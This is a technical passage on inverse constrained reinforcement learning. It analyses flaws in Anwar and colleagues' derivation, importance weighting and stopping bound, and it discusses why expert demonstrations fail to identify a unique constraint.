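Anwar and colleagues give a proof that their objective recovers the maximum entropy policy, which assigns zero probability to every trajectory whose cost exceeds the budget and probability proportional to exp(β r(τ)) to the rest. Only the first half of the proof is sound.

The first half holds λ fixed and finds the best policy. Let c(τ) be the cost of a trajectory, and compare any policy π with the distribution

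π_λ(τ) = exp(β(r(τ) − λ c(τ))) / Z_λ.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π_λ works out as

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = log Z_λ − β [ E(r − λc) + H(π)/β ].

The expression in square brackets is the objective without the constant λα. Since log Z_λ doesn't depend on π, the objective is largest when the divergence is smallest, at π = π_λ.

The second half of the proof chooses λ to make the probability of each trajectory as small as possible. It sets λ = 0 for trajectories within the budget and lets λ go to infinity for those over it. This gives the truncated distribution, but it chooses λ separately for each trajectory, while the objective and the algorithm each have only one λ.

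To find the correct value, we can substitute π_λ back into the objective, which leaves a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = (1/β) log Z_λ + λα.

Its slope is α − E(c), where the expected cost is that of π_λ. The function is convex, so it is smallest where the slope is zero. The right λ is therefore the one price at which the policy's average cost equals the budget, or zero if the policy is within the budget anyway. Calling this price λ*, the exact solution is

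π*(τ) = exp(β(r(τ) − λ* c(τ))) / Z.

This penalized distribution makes costly trajectories rarer without removing them, and also changes the relative odds of trajectories within the budget.

The three routes from the earlier example, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and β = 1, show how much this matters. Suppose the network assigns them trajectory scores of 0.5, 0.98 and 1, so their costs are 0.5, 0.02 and 0, and the budget is 0.01. The table compares the distribution that the likelihood gradient requires, proportional to exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ), with the truncated distribution and the exact solution.

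| Route | Cost | Required by the gradient | Truncated, as in the proof | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.362 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.136 | 1 | 0.500 |

The truncated policy never takes route 2, the expert's route, because that route's cost of 0.02 is just over the budget. The exact solution has λ* = 50 and takes route 2 half the time, which brings the average cost to exactly 0.01. Neither policy matches the distribution that the gradient requires, in which route 1 is still the most common choice.

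The proof's conclusion holds in a limiting case. If every trajectory has a cost of exactly 0 or 1, the exact solution gives the forbidden trajectories a total probability of at most α and leaves the odds among the others unchanged. As α shrinks to zero, this solution becomes the truncated distribution, which in this case is also the distribution the gradient requires. So the forward step roughly matches the derivation once the network's outputs are close to 0 or 1, but may be far from it early in training, when most of the learning happens.

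A different cost would remove the mismatch. Liu and colleagues define the cost of a trajectory as −Σ log ζ, the negative logarithm of the product. If we use this cost and fix λ at 1/β, the penalized distribution becomes

exp(β r(τ) + log ζ(τ)) / Z = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z,

which is exactly what the gradient requires. This cost doesn't saturate either, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The drawback is that a fixed λ no longer enforces a budget, so the policy may keep taking a route until the network has pushed its score very low.

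### A budget of zero and no entropy bonus

Anwar and colleagues write that they set the budget α to a very small value, and they note that no policy would satisfy the constraint if α were exactly zero. However, their hyperparameter list gives both α and the entropy weight as zero in every experiment. The zero for α could be a rounded figure, but the same list includes learning rates as small as 0.00003.

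The experiments use five environments, including LapGridWorld, a track on a small grid; Point, a simple moving robot; Ant, a four-legged robot; and Ant-Broken, the same four-legged robot with two legs disabled.

| Setting | LapGridWorld, HalfCheetah, Point | Ant, Ant-Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Initial λ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Budget α | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy weight 1/β | 0 | 0 |
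| Learning rate of the policy | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Discount γ, reward and cost | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| κ for reward advantages | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| κ for cost advantages | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The policy and both value networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, and PPO's target divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.01.

PPO samples its actions at random, so the trained policy keeps some spread even without an entropy bonus. But nothing in the objective holds that spread at the level the maximum entropy model requires. The proof above depends on the entropy term, so it doesn't apply to this case.

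A more serious effect of the zero budget is that λ can never fall. With α = 0, the multiplier update adds η Jᶜ, which can't be negative because no step has a negative cost. A sigmoid output is also always below 1, so every step has some positive cost and λ rises at every update, even if the policy does exactly what the expert does. In 32-bit arithmetic, an output very close to 1 can round to exactly 1, but this can only stop λ from rising, not make it fall.

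Suppose a HalfCheetah policy has a score of 0.99 at every step, so its discounted cost is about 1. If the multiplier update uses that figure with η = 0.1, each update raises λ by 0.1, and after 1,000 updates λ is about 101. Raising the average score from 0.990 to 0.991 then offsets a loss of about 10 points of discounted reward. The policy therefore gives up reward to visit the state-action pairs with the highest scores, although the constraint was only meant to separate allowed pairs from forbidden ones.

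Every policy is over budget, so the objective keeps falling as λ grows and has no minimum over λ. Training therefore has no equilibrium to reach. The convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues excludes this case because it assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the budget. The proof also requires λ to change much more slowly than the policy. In the table, λ's learning rate is hundreds to tens of thousands of times the policy's, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because PPO makes many policy updates for each update of λ and the gradients have different scales. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink over time.

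A positive budget lets λ fall again, but only if some policy can bring its cost below that budget. Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint as a budget equal to the smallest cost of any trajectory, which is usually zero. With a sigmoid network, this smallest cost is positive and changes whenever the backward step updates the network. If the cost is an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.01 requires an average score of at least 0.99999. Until the network gives some complete trajectory an average score that high, λ behaves as it does with a budget of zero.

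## Importance sampling and early stopping in the constraint update

The likelihood gradient requires trajectories from a policy trained under the current feasibility network, so strictly we would have to retrain the policy after every update to that network. Each gradient step on a small network would then take a complete reinforcement learning run. For HalfCheetah, the feasibility network has 521 parameters if it receives all 18 state and 6 action dimensions, about a tenth as many as the policy network.

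Anwar and colleagues train a policy once and use its rollouts for up to ten updates to the constraint network. If the network needs 200 updates, this takes as few as 20 training runs instead of 200.

However, the rollouts go out of date after the first update. Once a pair's score has fallen, a retrained policy would visit that pair less, but the old rollouts still contain it just as often, so further updates keep pushing its score down. Importance sampling corrects for this by using the old policy's samples to estimate averages under the new policy. It weights each sample by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For example, a run that is half as likely under the new policy counts half as much.

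### From the exact weight to the per-step weight

Let ζ_old be the network at the last forward step and ζ_new the network after some updates. Under the maximum entropy model, the matching policies are

π_old(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ_old(τ) / Z_old,  π_new(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ_new(τ) / Z_new.

The importance weight is the second divided by the first:

π_new(τ) / π_old(τ) = [ζ_new(τ) / ζ_old(τ)] × (Z_old / Z_new).

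The reward cancels, so the weight depends only on the two networks. Write ω(τ) for the ratio in square brackets, which is easy to compute for any recorded trajectory. The partition functions are hard to compute separately, but the weight needs only their ratio:

Z_new = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ_old(τ) ω(τ) dτ = Z_old E_old[ω(τ)].

So Z_new / Z_old equals ω̄, the average of ω over the old policy's trajectories, and the exact weight is ω(τ) / ω̄.

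An earlier version of the paper by Anwar and colleagues used this weight, estimating ω̄ from the sampled trajectories. The published version gives each step its own weight instead,

ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a),

and the gradient becomes

∇L ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ ∇log ζ_new(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ ω(ŝₜ, âₜ) ∇log ζ_new(ŝₜ, âₜ),

where the first sum runs over the N expert trajectories and the second over M trajectories from the old policy.

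Two approximations separate this from the exact weight. One treats Z as unchanged by the update, which sets ω̄ to 1. The other treats the time steps as independent. In the exact version, every step carries the weight of its whole trajectory, which is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the ratios at different steps were statistically independent under the old policy, ω̄ would be the product of their separate averages. All the factors except the one for step t would then cancel:

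E[ω(τ) ∇log ζ_new(sₜ, aₜ)] / ω̄ = E[ωₜ ∇log ζ_new(sₜ, aₜ)] / E[ωₜ],

where ωₜ is the ratio at step t. Taking the average E[ωₜ] to be 1 as well leaves the published weight.

The per-step weight has a practical advantage on long trajectories, even though steps are far from independent, since each one determines where the next begins. Suppose a HalfCheetah run spends 500 of its 1,000 steps in a region where every score falls by 1%. Its per-step weights are all 0.99 or 1, but its trajectory ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so under trajectory weighting the run gets about 1/150 the weight of one that stayed out of the region. After a few such updates, the estimate may depend on one or two of the sampled runs.

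### Two trajectories with two steps each

A small example separates the effects of the two approximations. The old policy takes trajectories A and B with equal probability, and each has two steps. All the scores start at 1, then an update lowers the score of B's second step to 0.1. (A sigmoid can only approach 1, but that makes no difference here.)

The trajectory ratios are 1 for A and 0.1 for B, and their average is 0.55. The exact weights are therefore 1/0.55 = 1.82 for A and 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 for B, and the new policy would take A 91% of the time.

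| Step | Exact weight | Only Z treated as unchanged | Only steps treated as independent | Both (published rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1.82 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, second | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 | 1 |
| B, first | 0.18 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, second | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

Treating Z as unchanged makes every weight too small by the same factor, so the ratio between the two trajectories' weights stays at ten to one. Treating the steps as independent gives correct weights for the second steps but wrong ones for the first. B's first step always leads to the penalized step, so the new policy would rarely take it, but the per-step rule leaves that first step's weight at 1 because its own score has not changed.

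This affects which steps the network learns to forbid. Suppose the expert always takes A. With exact weights, both steps of B now get a downward push of 0.09, the probability that the new policy takes B. With the published weights, the push on the second step is 0.05, but the push on the first step is still 0.50, the same as without weights. Further updates from the same rollouts therefore mainly penalize the step leading to the forbidden one. If the expert also takes that first step on its way somewhere else, its visits push the score back up. Otherwise the learned constraint may spread from the forbidden step to the steps before it.

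### The weights as a brake

The per-step weights also limit how far a score can move between two forward steps. Suppose that the network could set the score of each pair independently. Let ρ_expert and ρ_policy be the occupancy measures of the expert and the old policy, without discounting here because the gradient counts every step equally, and with runs of equal length. The push on log ζ_new(s, a) is then proportional to

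ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_policy(s, a) × ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a).

As the score falls, the second term shrinks with it. The push reaches zero at

ζ_new(s, a) = ζ_old(s, a) × ρ_expert(s, a) / ρ_policy(s, a).

The update moves the score towards this value from either side, so the score settles there. If the formula gives more than 1, the score rises towards 1, the upper limit of the sigmoid.

Without the weights, the push is ρ_expert − ρ_policy regardless of the current score, so given enough updates the score goes to 0 or 1, even if the difference in visits is tiny. The table shows where a score of 0.8 would end up.

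| Expert's share of steps at the pair | Policy's share | Resting score with weights | Resting score without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 10% | 1 | 1 |

The third row is the most important in practice. The HalfCheetah experiment has only ten expert trajectories, so a difference between 10% and 11% could easily be chance. Without importance weights, the network would forbid a pair that the expert uses regularly, whereas with them the pair's score falls by 9% and then stays there until there is a new policy.

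The importance weights slow down a persistent error but don't remove it, because they all return to 1 at every forward step, when ζ_old becomes the current network. If the next policy again visits the pair 11% of the time, the score falls by another 9%, and after ten such rounds it would be about 0.31.

Exact weights lead to nearly the same rule for whole trajectories. If the network could assign any score to each trajectory, the update would stop when the new policy's distribution equalled the expert's. This happens when ζ_new(τ) is proportional to ζ_old(τ) times the expert's probability of τ divided by the old policy's. The condition determines the scores only up to a common factor, because Z absorbs that factor. The published rule ignores the change in Z, which fixes the factor and so determines the scores themselves.

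A real network can't set each score separately, and ten updates may not be enough to reach the resting point. Anwar and colleagues train the network with Adam, an optimizer that moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter can move by about 0.1 over the ten updates in a backward step. In the HalfCheetah network, which has 20 hidden units, changes of that size in the output layer alone could take a score from 0.5 to about 0.1.

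### The stopping rule and the full algorithm

Importance weights become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. In the example with two trajectories, weights of 1.82 and 0.18 make the pair worth only about 1.2 equally weighted samples. Anwar and colleagues therefore stop updating the network when the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is too large.

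The divergence depends on which policy comes first, so they check both directions. The forward divergence, KL(π_old ‖ π_new), is large if the new policy has nearly abandoned something the old one did often. The reverse divergence, KL(π_new ‖ π_old), is large if the new policy often does something the old one rarely did. They give an upper bound for each:

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ 2 log ω̄,

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ E_old[(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

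Here ω(τ) is again the ratio for the whole trajectory. Both averages use the old policy's trajectories, so the check doesn't require training the new policy. The backward step ends when the forward bound exceeds 10, when the reverse bound exceeds 2.5, or after ten iterations. Anwar and colleagues use these three settings in every environment where they train a constraint network.

This stopping rule compares two successive policies and ends only the current backward step, whereas Scobee and Sastry's rule compares the demonstrations with the model and ends the whole search.

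The complete training algorithm is:

```
Inputs: expert trajectories D, rounds N, trajectories per batch M,
        backward iterations B = 10,
        forward limit 10, reverse limit 2.5

initialize the network ζ and the policy π at random

repeat N times:

    # forward step
    train π with PPO-Lagrangian on the reward r and the cost 1 − ζ

    # backward step
    ζ_old ← copy of ζ
    repeat at most B times:
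        run π in the nominal environment to get M trajectories
        for every step (s, a) in these trajectories:
            ω(s, a) ← ζ(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a)
        update ζ along the weighted gradient,
            plus a regularizer that favors scores near 1
        recompute ω and the two divergence bounds
        if either bound exceeds its limit: end the backward step

return π and ζ
```

Each iteration of the inner loop samples new trajectories from the same policy, the one that the last forward step produced. Running a trained policy takes little computation compared with training one. In the first backward iteration, ζ equals ζ_old, so every weight is 1 and the update is unweighted.

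### An error in the forward bound

The forward bound fails on the example with two trajectories. The old policy takes each trajectory with probability 0.5, and the new one takes them with probabilities 0.909 and 0.091. The true forward divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.909) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.091) = 0.55.

The average ratio ω̄ also happens to be 0.55, so the stated bound is 2 × log 0.55 = −1.20. A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so −1.20 can't be an upper bound on it.

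The mistake comes from an inverted ratio in the appendix. The derivation starts correctly from

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = E_old[log(ζ_old(τ) / ζ_new(τ))] + log(Z_new / Z_old).

Anwar and colleagues then define ω for this derivation as ζ_old/ζ_new, the reciprocal of the importance weight. The first term becomes E[log ω]. The second term contains the average of ζ_new/ζ_old, so it should be log E[1/ω], but they write log E[ω]. They then apply Jensen's inequality, E[log ω] ≤ log E[ω], to get the upper bound 2 log E[ω].

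With the appendix's definition of ω, this expression isn't a valid bound in general, although it gives 2 × log 5.5 = 3.41 in the example, which is above 0.55. If the scores of all trajectories double, the policy stays the same and the divergence is zero, but the expression gives 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39. If ω is the importance weight instead, the bound also fails whenever scores fall.

No bound is needed here. With ω as the importance weight, the forward divergence is exactly

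KL(π_old ‖ π_new) = log ω̄ − E_old[log ω(τ)],

and the same trajectories can be used to estimate it. In the example this gives −0.60 + 1.15 = 0.55.

The error means that the forward check doesn't respond to the changes it should detect. When the network only lowers scores on the policy's trajectories, ω̄ is below 1 and the stated bound is negative. The bound exceeds 10 only if ω̄ is above e⁵, or about 148, which requires scores to rise. On long trajectories, a small rise is enough. If all 1,000 scores in every trajectory go from 0.5 to 0.505, the bound is 19.9 and the backward step ends. But the policy has no reason to change, because every trajectory's score has risen by the same factor.

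### Why the reverse bound is enough

The reverse bound is correct. In the example the true reverse divergence is 0.39 and the bound is 0.94. The bound also turns out to equal the sum of the two divergences, 0.55 + 0.39. This is true in general. The exact reverse divergence is

KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = E_old[ω(τ) log ω(τ)] / ω̄ − log ω̄,

and adding the exact forward divergence cancels log ω̄ and leaves

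E_old[ω(τ) log ω(τ)] / ω̄ − E_old[log ω(τ)] = E_old[(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

Keeping this quantity below 2.5 therefore keeps both divergences below 2.5, so a correct forward check with a limit of 10 would never stop anything the reverse check had not already stopped. This makes the error in the forward bound less harmful than it looks, and the simplest fix is to delete the forward check.

A limit of 2.5 can be loose for short trajectories and strict for long ones. In the example, the score of B's second step could fall from 1 to about 0.006 before the bound reached 2.5. But if half of the HalfCheetah runs spend 500 steps in a region that the other half never enter, the bound reaches 2.5 when the network lowers every score in that region by slightly more than 1%. LapGridWorld and HalfCheetah both use this limit, although their runs have 200 and 1,000 steps respectively.

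### Routes missing from the old rollouts

The importance weights and the stopping rule both depend on trajectories sampled from the old policy, so reweighting cannot account for a route that does not appear among them.

The lion's bridge shows what can go wrong. With rewards of −6 for the lower route and −10 for the upper one, β = 1 and all scores at 1, the maximum entropy policy takes the lower route 98.2% of the time. There is an 83% chance that ten sampled runs all take it. Suppose they do, and the network then lowers the score of one step on the lower bridge to 0.01. The new maximum entropy policy would take the upper route 65% of the time. The true reverse bound is 2.90, so the backward step should end.

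But all ten sampled runs have the same ratio, 0.01, so their average is also 0.01 and the estimated bound is zero, as it would be if the policy had not changed. With normalized trajectory weights, as in the earlier version of the paper, each run would still have a weight of 1 and would lower the scores on the bridge at full strength.

The published per-step weights work better in this case. When the penalized step's score falls to 0.01, its weight does too, so its downward push nearly disappears even though the sample contains no alternative route. But the other steps on the bridge keep their full weight, and their scores keep falling if the expert never visits them.

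This situation is likely in the reported experiments, because without an entropy bonus nothing rewards the policy for taking several routes. The cost budget also keeps the trained policies from following the maximum entropy formula used to derive the weights. If the score of the lower bridge drops, a retrained policy could abandon it completely, while the formula predicts only that the policy will use it less. The weights are therefore better understood as a way to damp the updates than as an accurate forecast of the next policy.

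### The ablation on HalfCheetah

Anwar and colleagues tested importance sampling and early stopping on HalfCheetah, in the task where the robot may not run backwards beyond a certain point. They compared using both techniques, each alone, and neither. For each variant, they varied the number of backward iterations and averaged the results over five random seeds, keeping the other settings from the main experiment.

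They measured the reward in the constrained environment, where an episode ends at the first violation, and the average number of violations per step in the nominal environment. Their reference was the best reward and the lowest number of violations that the full method reached in the main experiment. They conclude that importance sampling and early stopping are both important to the method's success.

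Varying the number of backward iterations is a sensible way to test importance sampling and early stopping. With a single iteration, the variants with and without them are identical, because all the weights are 1 and there is no later update to stop. The rollouts become more out of date with each further iteration, so there is more for the two methods to correct.

The ablation does not show why the weights help. They both correct for old rollouts and slow changes in each score, and losing either effect could explain the worse results without them. A variant with the exact normalized weights, or one without weights but with a lower learning rate, would help separate these explanations. Early stopping raises a similar question, because fewer updates per round also mean smaller changes to the network, regardless of the divergence between the policies. A fixed limit of three or four iterations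 might do as well on HalfCheetah, but it would not adapt to a network that changes quickly in one round and slowly in the next, which is the main reason to measure the divergence.

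## Why demonstrations do not single out one constraint

An unknown quantity is identifiable if different values of it always lead to different data, so that enough data would reveal the true value. The constraint in ICRL is not identifiable, because two different constraints can lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way. In that case, we could not tell which constraint the expert was following from any number of demonstrations, even if the forward and backward steps worked perfectly.

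Liu and colleagues give an example in which three different constraints all explain an expert's detour across a small map. Blocked cells in the central row explain why the expert takes the longer route. Blocked cells in the top and bottom rows have little influence on its behavior, so a constraint can include or omit them.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Most of the ambiguity concerns regions that the expert had no reason to enter, such as the 12-step crossing in the lion example. An expert that always picks the best route leaves no evidence about this crossing, but one that sometimes picks worse routes does. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1 and the lower bridge closed, an expert would use a safe 12-step crossing 11.9% of the time. The chance of never seeing it is 28% in ten recordings and 0.2% in 50, so with enough recordings, its absence becomes evidence that it is unsafe.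 But absence is useful evidence only for routes that are slightly worse than the expert's. The expert would use a safe 20-step crossing about once in 22,000 trips, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 66,000 recordings.

Even unlimited demonstrations from such an expert would show only which complete trajectories are allowed. If a corridor leads only into a forbidden pit, every trajectory through the corridor is already forbidden, so forbidding the corridor too would not change the data.

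The training method also creates ambiguity. Training directly adjusts only the scores of state-action pairs that the expert or the policy visits. The score of an unvisited pair depends on the network's initial weights and on updates to similar pairs, so two training runs can give it very different scores and still produce the same policy.

Costs can differ in scale without affecting behavior. Under a hard constraint, a step is forbidden whether it costs 1 or 100. Under a soft constraint, doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the same policies within the budget and halves the Lagrange multiplier λ.

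### The over-conservative solution

Several constraints can fit the demonstrations but give them different likelihoods. In the example with three routes, the demonstration of route 2 has a likelihood of 0.731 if only route 1 is forbidden. Forbidding route 3 as well raises the likelihood to 1, because route 2 is then the only route left.

If route 3 is allowed, an expert would take it 26.9% of the time, so there is a 4% chance that ten demonstrations all follow route 2. If they all do, the constraint that wrongly forbids route 3 makes the data 23 times more likely than the true constraint does. A single demonstration of route 3 would rule out the wrong constraint, but until one appears, the wrong constraint has the higher likelihood.

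An over-conservative solution is a learned constraint that fits the demonstrations but forbids more than the true constraint does. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search limits this problem by stopping early. They also mention restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, which requires some prior knowledge of the system.

The problem is worse for robots with continuous states, because two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. Maximum likelihood alone would allow only the recorded points and forbid everything between them. In practice, a small network trained for a limited number of steps is too smooth to fit such a fine boundary. How much of the unvisited state space it forbids therefore depends on the network's size and the length of training, as well as on the demonstrations.

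Gradient training can also err in the other direction and leave a score too high. Without an entropy bonus, the policy may never try route 3, so that route's score stays near its starting value, even though a score of zero would give a higher likelihood.

### What a known reward settles

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that ICRL methods assume an observable reward and look for the minimum constraint set in order to guarantee identifiability. Written out, the argument is:

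1. The expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows.
2. The reward is known and covers everything the expert values.
3. Some other route would have earned more than the expert's route.
4. Therefore, that route contains at least one forbidden pair.
5. The true constraint forbids no more pairs than it takes to explain the expert's behavior.
6. Therefore, any pair that is not needed for this explanation is allowed.

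Steps 1 to 4 are the argument about the lion's bridge, which is sound if the reward is right. Step 5 assumes that routes earning less than the expert's are safe. This assumption is a convention for choosing among explanations, and the 12-step crossing may well have a second lion.

Step 5 does not always leave a single answer either. Forbidding any one of the six steps on the lower bridge is enough to explain why the expert avoids the bridge, so there are six equally small constraints. The feasibility network has the same problem because the likelihood depends only on the product of the step scores. If two steps belong only to the lower route, scores of 0.1 and 1 give the same likelihood as two scores of about 0.316.

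Knowing the reward also does not determine the scale of a cost that the expert never incurs. The constraint network still gets no gradient from state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the policy visits.

### The test on four grid maps

The whole constraint that a network has learned is hard to see on a robot, so the benchmark includes a seven-by-seven grid with four layouts of forbidden cells, where the learned constraint can be drawn next to the true one. The demonstrations come from an agent trained with the true constraint. Because the grid is small, the methods replace PPO with policy iteration, which computes the best action in every cell.

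The test compares four methods: the maximum entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, a variant that learns a probability distribution for each score instead of a single value, a method that trains a binary classifier to separate expert trajectories from generated ones, and a method based on adversarial imitation.

Every method except the adversarial one learned a policy that closely matched the expert's. However, the constraints these methods recovered differed significantly from the true ones and were too large in most settings. The maximum entropy method and its variant both penalize the size of the constraint, but the penalty had only a limited effect.

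The comparison is visual, with no count of wrongly forbidden cells, so it does not show which method comes closest to the true constraint. But it is good evidence that matching the expert's policy is a poor test of whether the constraint is right. The benchmark's two main measures, the rate of violations and the reward collected before any violation, have the same weakness, because a constraint that forbids everything except the expert's path would do very well on both.

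The variant's distribution over scores could in principle show which pairs have little evidence behind them, but the variant still learned oversized constraints here.

### The set of feasible costs

Another approach is to describe all the costs that fit an expert's behavior instead of choosing one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for environments with finitely many states and actions. They call a cost feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and they keep only the feasible costs that forbid the fewest state-action pairs.

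They start from the expert's reward advantage Aʳ(s, a). This is the extra reward the expert would get by taking action a once in state s and then going back to its usual policy. The cost advantage Aᶜ(s, a) is the extra cost of doing the same thing. A cost belongs to the set if it meets these conditions for every pair:

| Does the expert take the action? | Reward advantage | Required cost advantage |
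|---|---|---|
| Yes | any | zero |
| No | positive | positive |
| No | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The middle row applies the lion argument to single actions. If an action would have earned more reward than the expert's action and the expert never takes it, it must have a higher constraint cost.

Yue and colleagues also write the set as a formula. With m for a scale that may differ from pair to pair, it is

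c(s, a) = m(s, a) Aʳ(s, a) + Vᶜ(s) − γ E[Vᶜ(s′)],

where Vᶜ(s) is the total cost the expert expects from state s onwards. The first term makes rejected actions with a higher reward expensive, by an amount that the expert's behavior does not determine. The other two terms shift cost between earlier and later steps, like charging a toll at the exit of a road instead of the entrance.

Under a hard constraint, the expert never incurs a cost, so Vᶜ is zero and only the first term remains. If costs can't be negative, m must be zero wherever the reward advantage is negative. The forbidden state-action pairs are then exactly those with a positive reward advantage, and only the size of their costs is undetermined.

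Yue and colleagues assume the expert's policy is known in every state where it has an allowed action, including states it never reaches. Their result therefore does not contradict the earlier finding, made without this assumption, that each of six different constraints explains why the expert avoids the lower bridge.

Suppose the lion is on the fourth of the six steps, and we know what the expert would do if it were placed on the bridge. After three steps, the expert could reach the goal in three more, but it turns back, which takes 3 + 10 = 13 steps. The method forbids the fourth step because its reward advantage is −3 − (−13) = 10. It forbids no other step. The third, for example, has an advantage of −2, because taking it adds one step out and one step back.

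This information is missing when every recording begins at the fork, but it would be present in recordings that begin partway along the bridge. Starting demonstrations in unusual places may therefore help more than adding recordings of the usual trip.

Routes that earn exactly as much as the expert's are a borderline case. Yue and colleagues say in their informal explanation that such a route must violate the constraint if it doesn't overlap with the expert's. But their formal conditions require no extra cost for an unused action with zero reward advantage. The formal version is right for their definition, because an optimal expert can always take the same one of two equally good routes. A maximum entropy expert would use both equally often, so if both were allowed, the chance that ten recordings would all show the same route is about 0.2%.

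Yue and colleagues also bound how much errors in the estimated policy and dynamics can change the cost. For a hard constraint, the error in the cost is at most m times the error in the reward advantage. If costs are at most 1 and the smallest non-zero advantage is 0.1, m can be as large as 10, so an error of 0.05 in the advantage can change the cost by 0.5. Constraints are therefore hardest to estimate where breaking them would add little reward.

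### Learning the reward when the constraint is known

The opposite problem, finding which rewards fit the expert when the constraint is known, has a similar ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study it in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Without a constraint, maximum entropy methods can identify the reward up to potential shaping, which adds η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] to the reward for any function η of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best.

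Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a small example of how a constraint adds to this ambiguity. An expert in a single state chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and its objective includes an entropy bonus. Without a constraint, it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but the constraint limits that action to 75%. An unconstrained expert would choose the better action 75% of the time if the reward difference were log 3, or about 1.10. Under the constraint, any difference of log 3 or more leads to the same behavior, so the true difference of 2 can't be recovered from the demonstrations.

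When a constraint is active, meaning that the expert uses up its whole budget, the demonstrations fit the true reward plus any non-negative multiple of the constraint's cost. Adding the cost makes costly states more rewarding, but the constraint blocks the extra visits this would encourage.

ICRL reverses the problem in this example. The rewards of 0 and 2 are known, and the cost must be inferred. The expert behaves as if the better action were worth only 1.10 more than the other, so its penalty must be 0.90 higher. The penalty is λ times the cost, and many combinations of λ and costs produce this difference. Fixing the budget doesn't make a soft cost unique. With a budget of 0.75, the costs could be 0 and 1 with λ = 0.90, or 0.3 and 0.9 with λ = 1.50. Both pairs of costs average 0.75 when the expert chooses the better action 75% of the time.

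More demonstrations would not single out one constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with enough long demonstrations, the learned policy is close to optimal for the expert's true reward. Their guarantee covers only the policy, so the learned reward can still be wrong.

The reward can be recovered exactly if it is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of these features can be reproduced by potential shaping and constraint costs. This also relies on the entropy bonus, which makes the expert try every action. A similar restriction might help in ICRL, such as letting the constraint depend only on a robot's position. But someone would have to know beforehand which features matter, and a neural network that takes any state and action as input doesn't have this restriction.

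### Demonstrators with several objectives

The argument for identifiability also assumes that the known reward is correct for every demonstrator. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object that real recordings often come from people with different preferences. Some drivers want the shortest route and others prefer a scenic one, but all must obey the same speed limits.

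In the three-route example, a wrong reward can make a route that demonstrators merely dislike look forbidden. Suppose nothing is forbidden, but route 1 has a reward of 0 for the demonstrators instead of 3. They would take it only 9% of the time, so there is a 39% chance that none of ten demonstrations would use it. Under the correct reward, forbidding route 1 makes those ten demonstrations 2.6 times as likely. Under the assumed reward of 3, it makes them about 57,000 times as likely, the same factor as when route 1 really is forbidden.

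Shah and colleagues instead learn the preferences and the shared constraint together. Their method sorts unlabeled trajectories into a fixed number of groups and learns a separate reward for each. It then forbids unvisited states one at a time, as long as forbidding each one raises the combined likelihood of all the groups by more than a threshold.

The tests use small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten demonstrations come from an expert that likes grass and ten from one that likes rocks. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the recovered constraint is 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If each cell counts as either right or wrong, these errors correspond to less than one, about six, and nine wrong cells out of 25.

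Most of this improvement does not seem to come from separating the two kinds of expert. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with a single group, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two groups. The F1 score, which combines how many forbidden cells the method finds with how many of its choices are correct, was 0.891 for one group and 0.907 for two. These figures are averages over 50 sets of demonstrations, and the differences are small compared with the variation between sets. Learning the reward from the data, which the single-group version still does, may matter more than having several rewards, although the methods differ in other ways too.

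Learning the reward brings back the ambiguity that a known reward was meant to remove. The method forbids water and gives it a negative reward for both experts. Once every water cell is forbidden, no allowed trajectory contains water, so the reward for water no longer affects the likelihood. The data can't show whether the experts dislike water or are unable to cross it.

The method also wrongly forbids some ordinary cells that neither expert visited. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 20, this error rate rises slightly as the grid grows from 25 to 100 cells, because the demonstrations cover less of it. Experts with different preferences can reduce these errors by visiting more of the grid, but cells that none of them has a reason to enter remain ambiguous.

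## Regularizers that keep the learned constraint small

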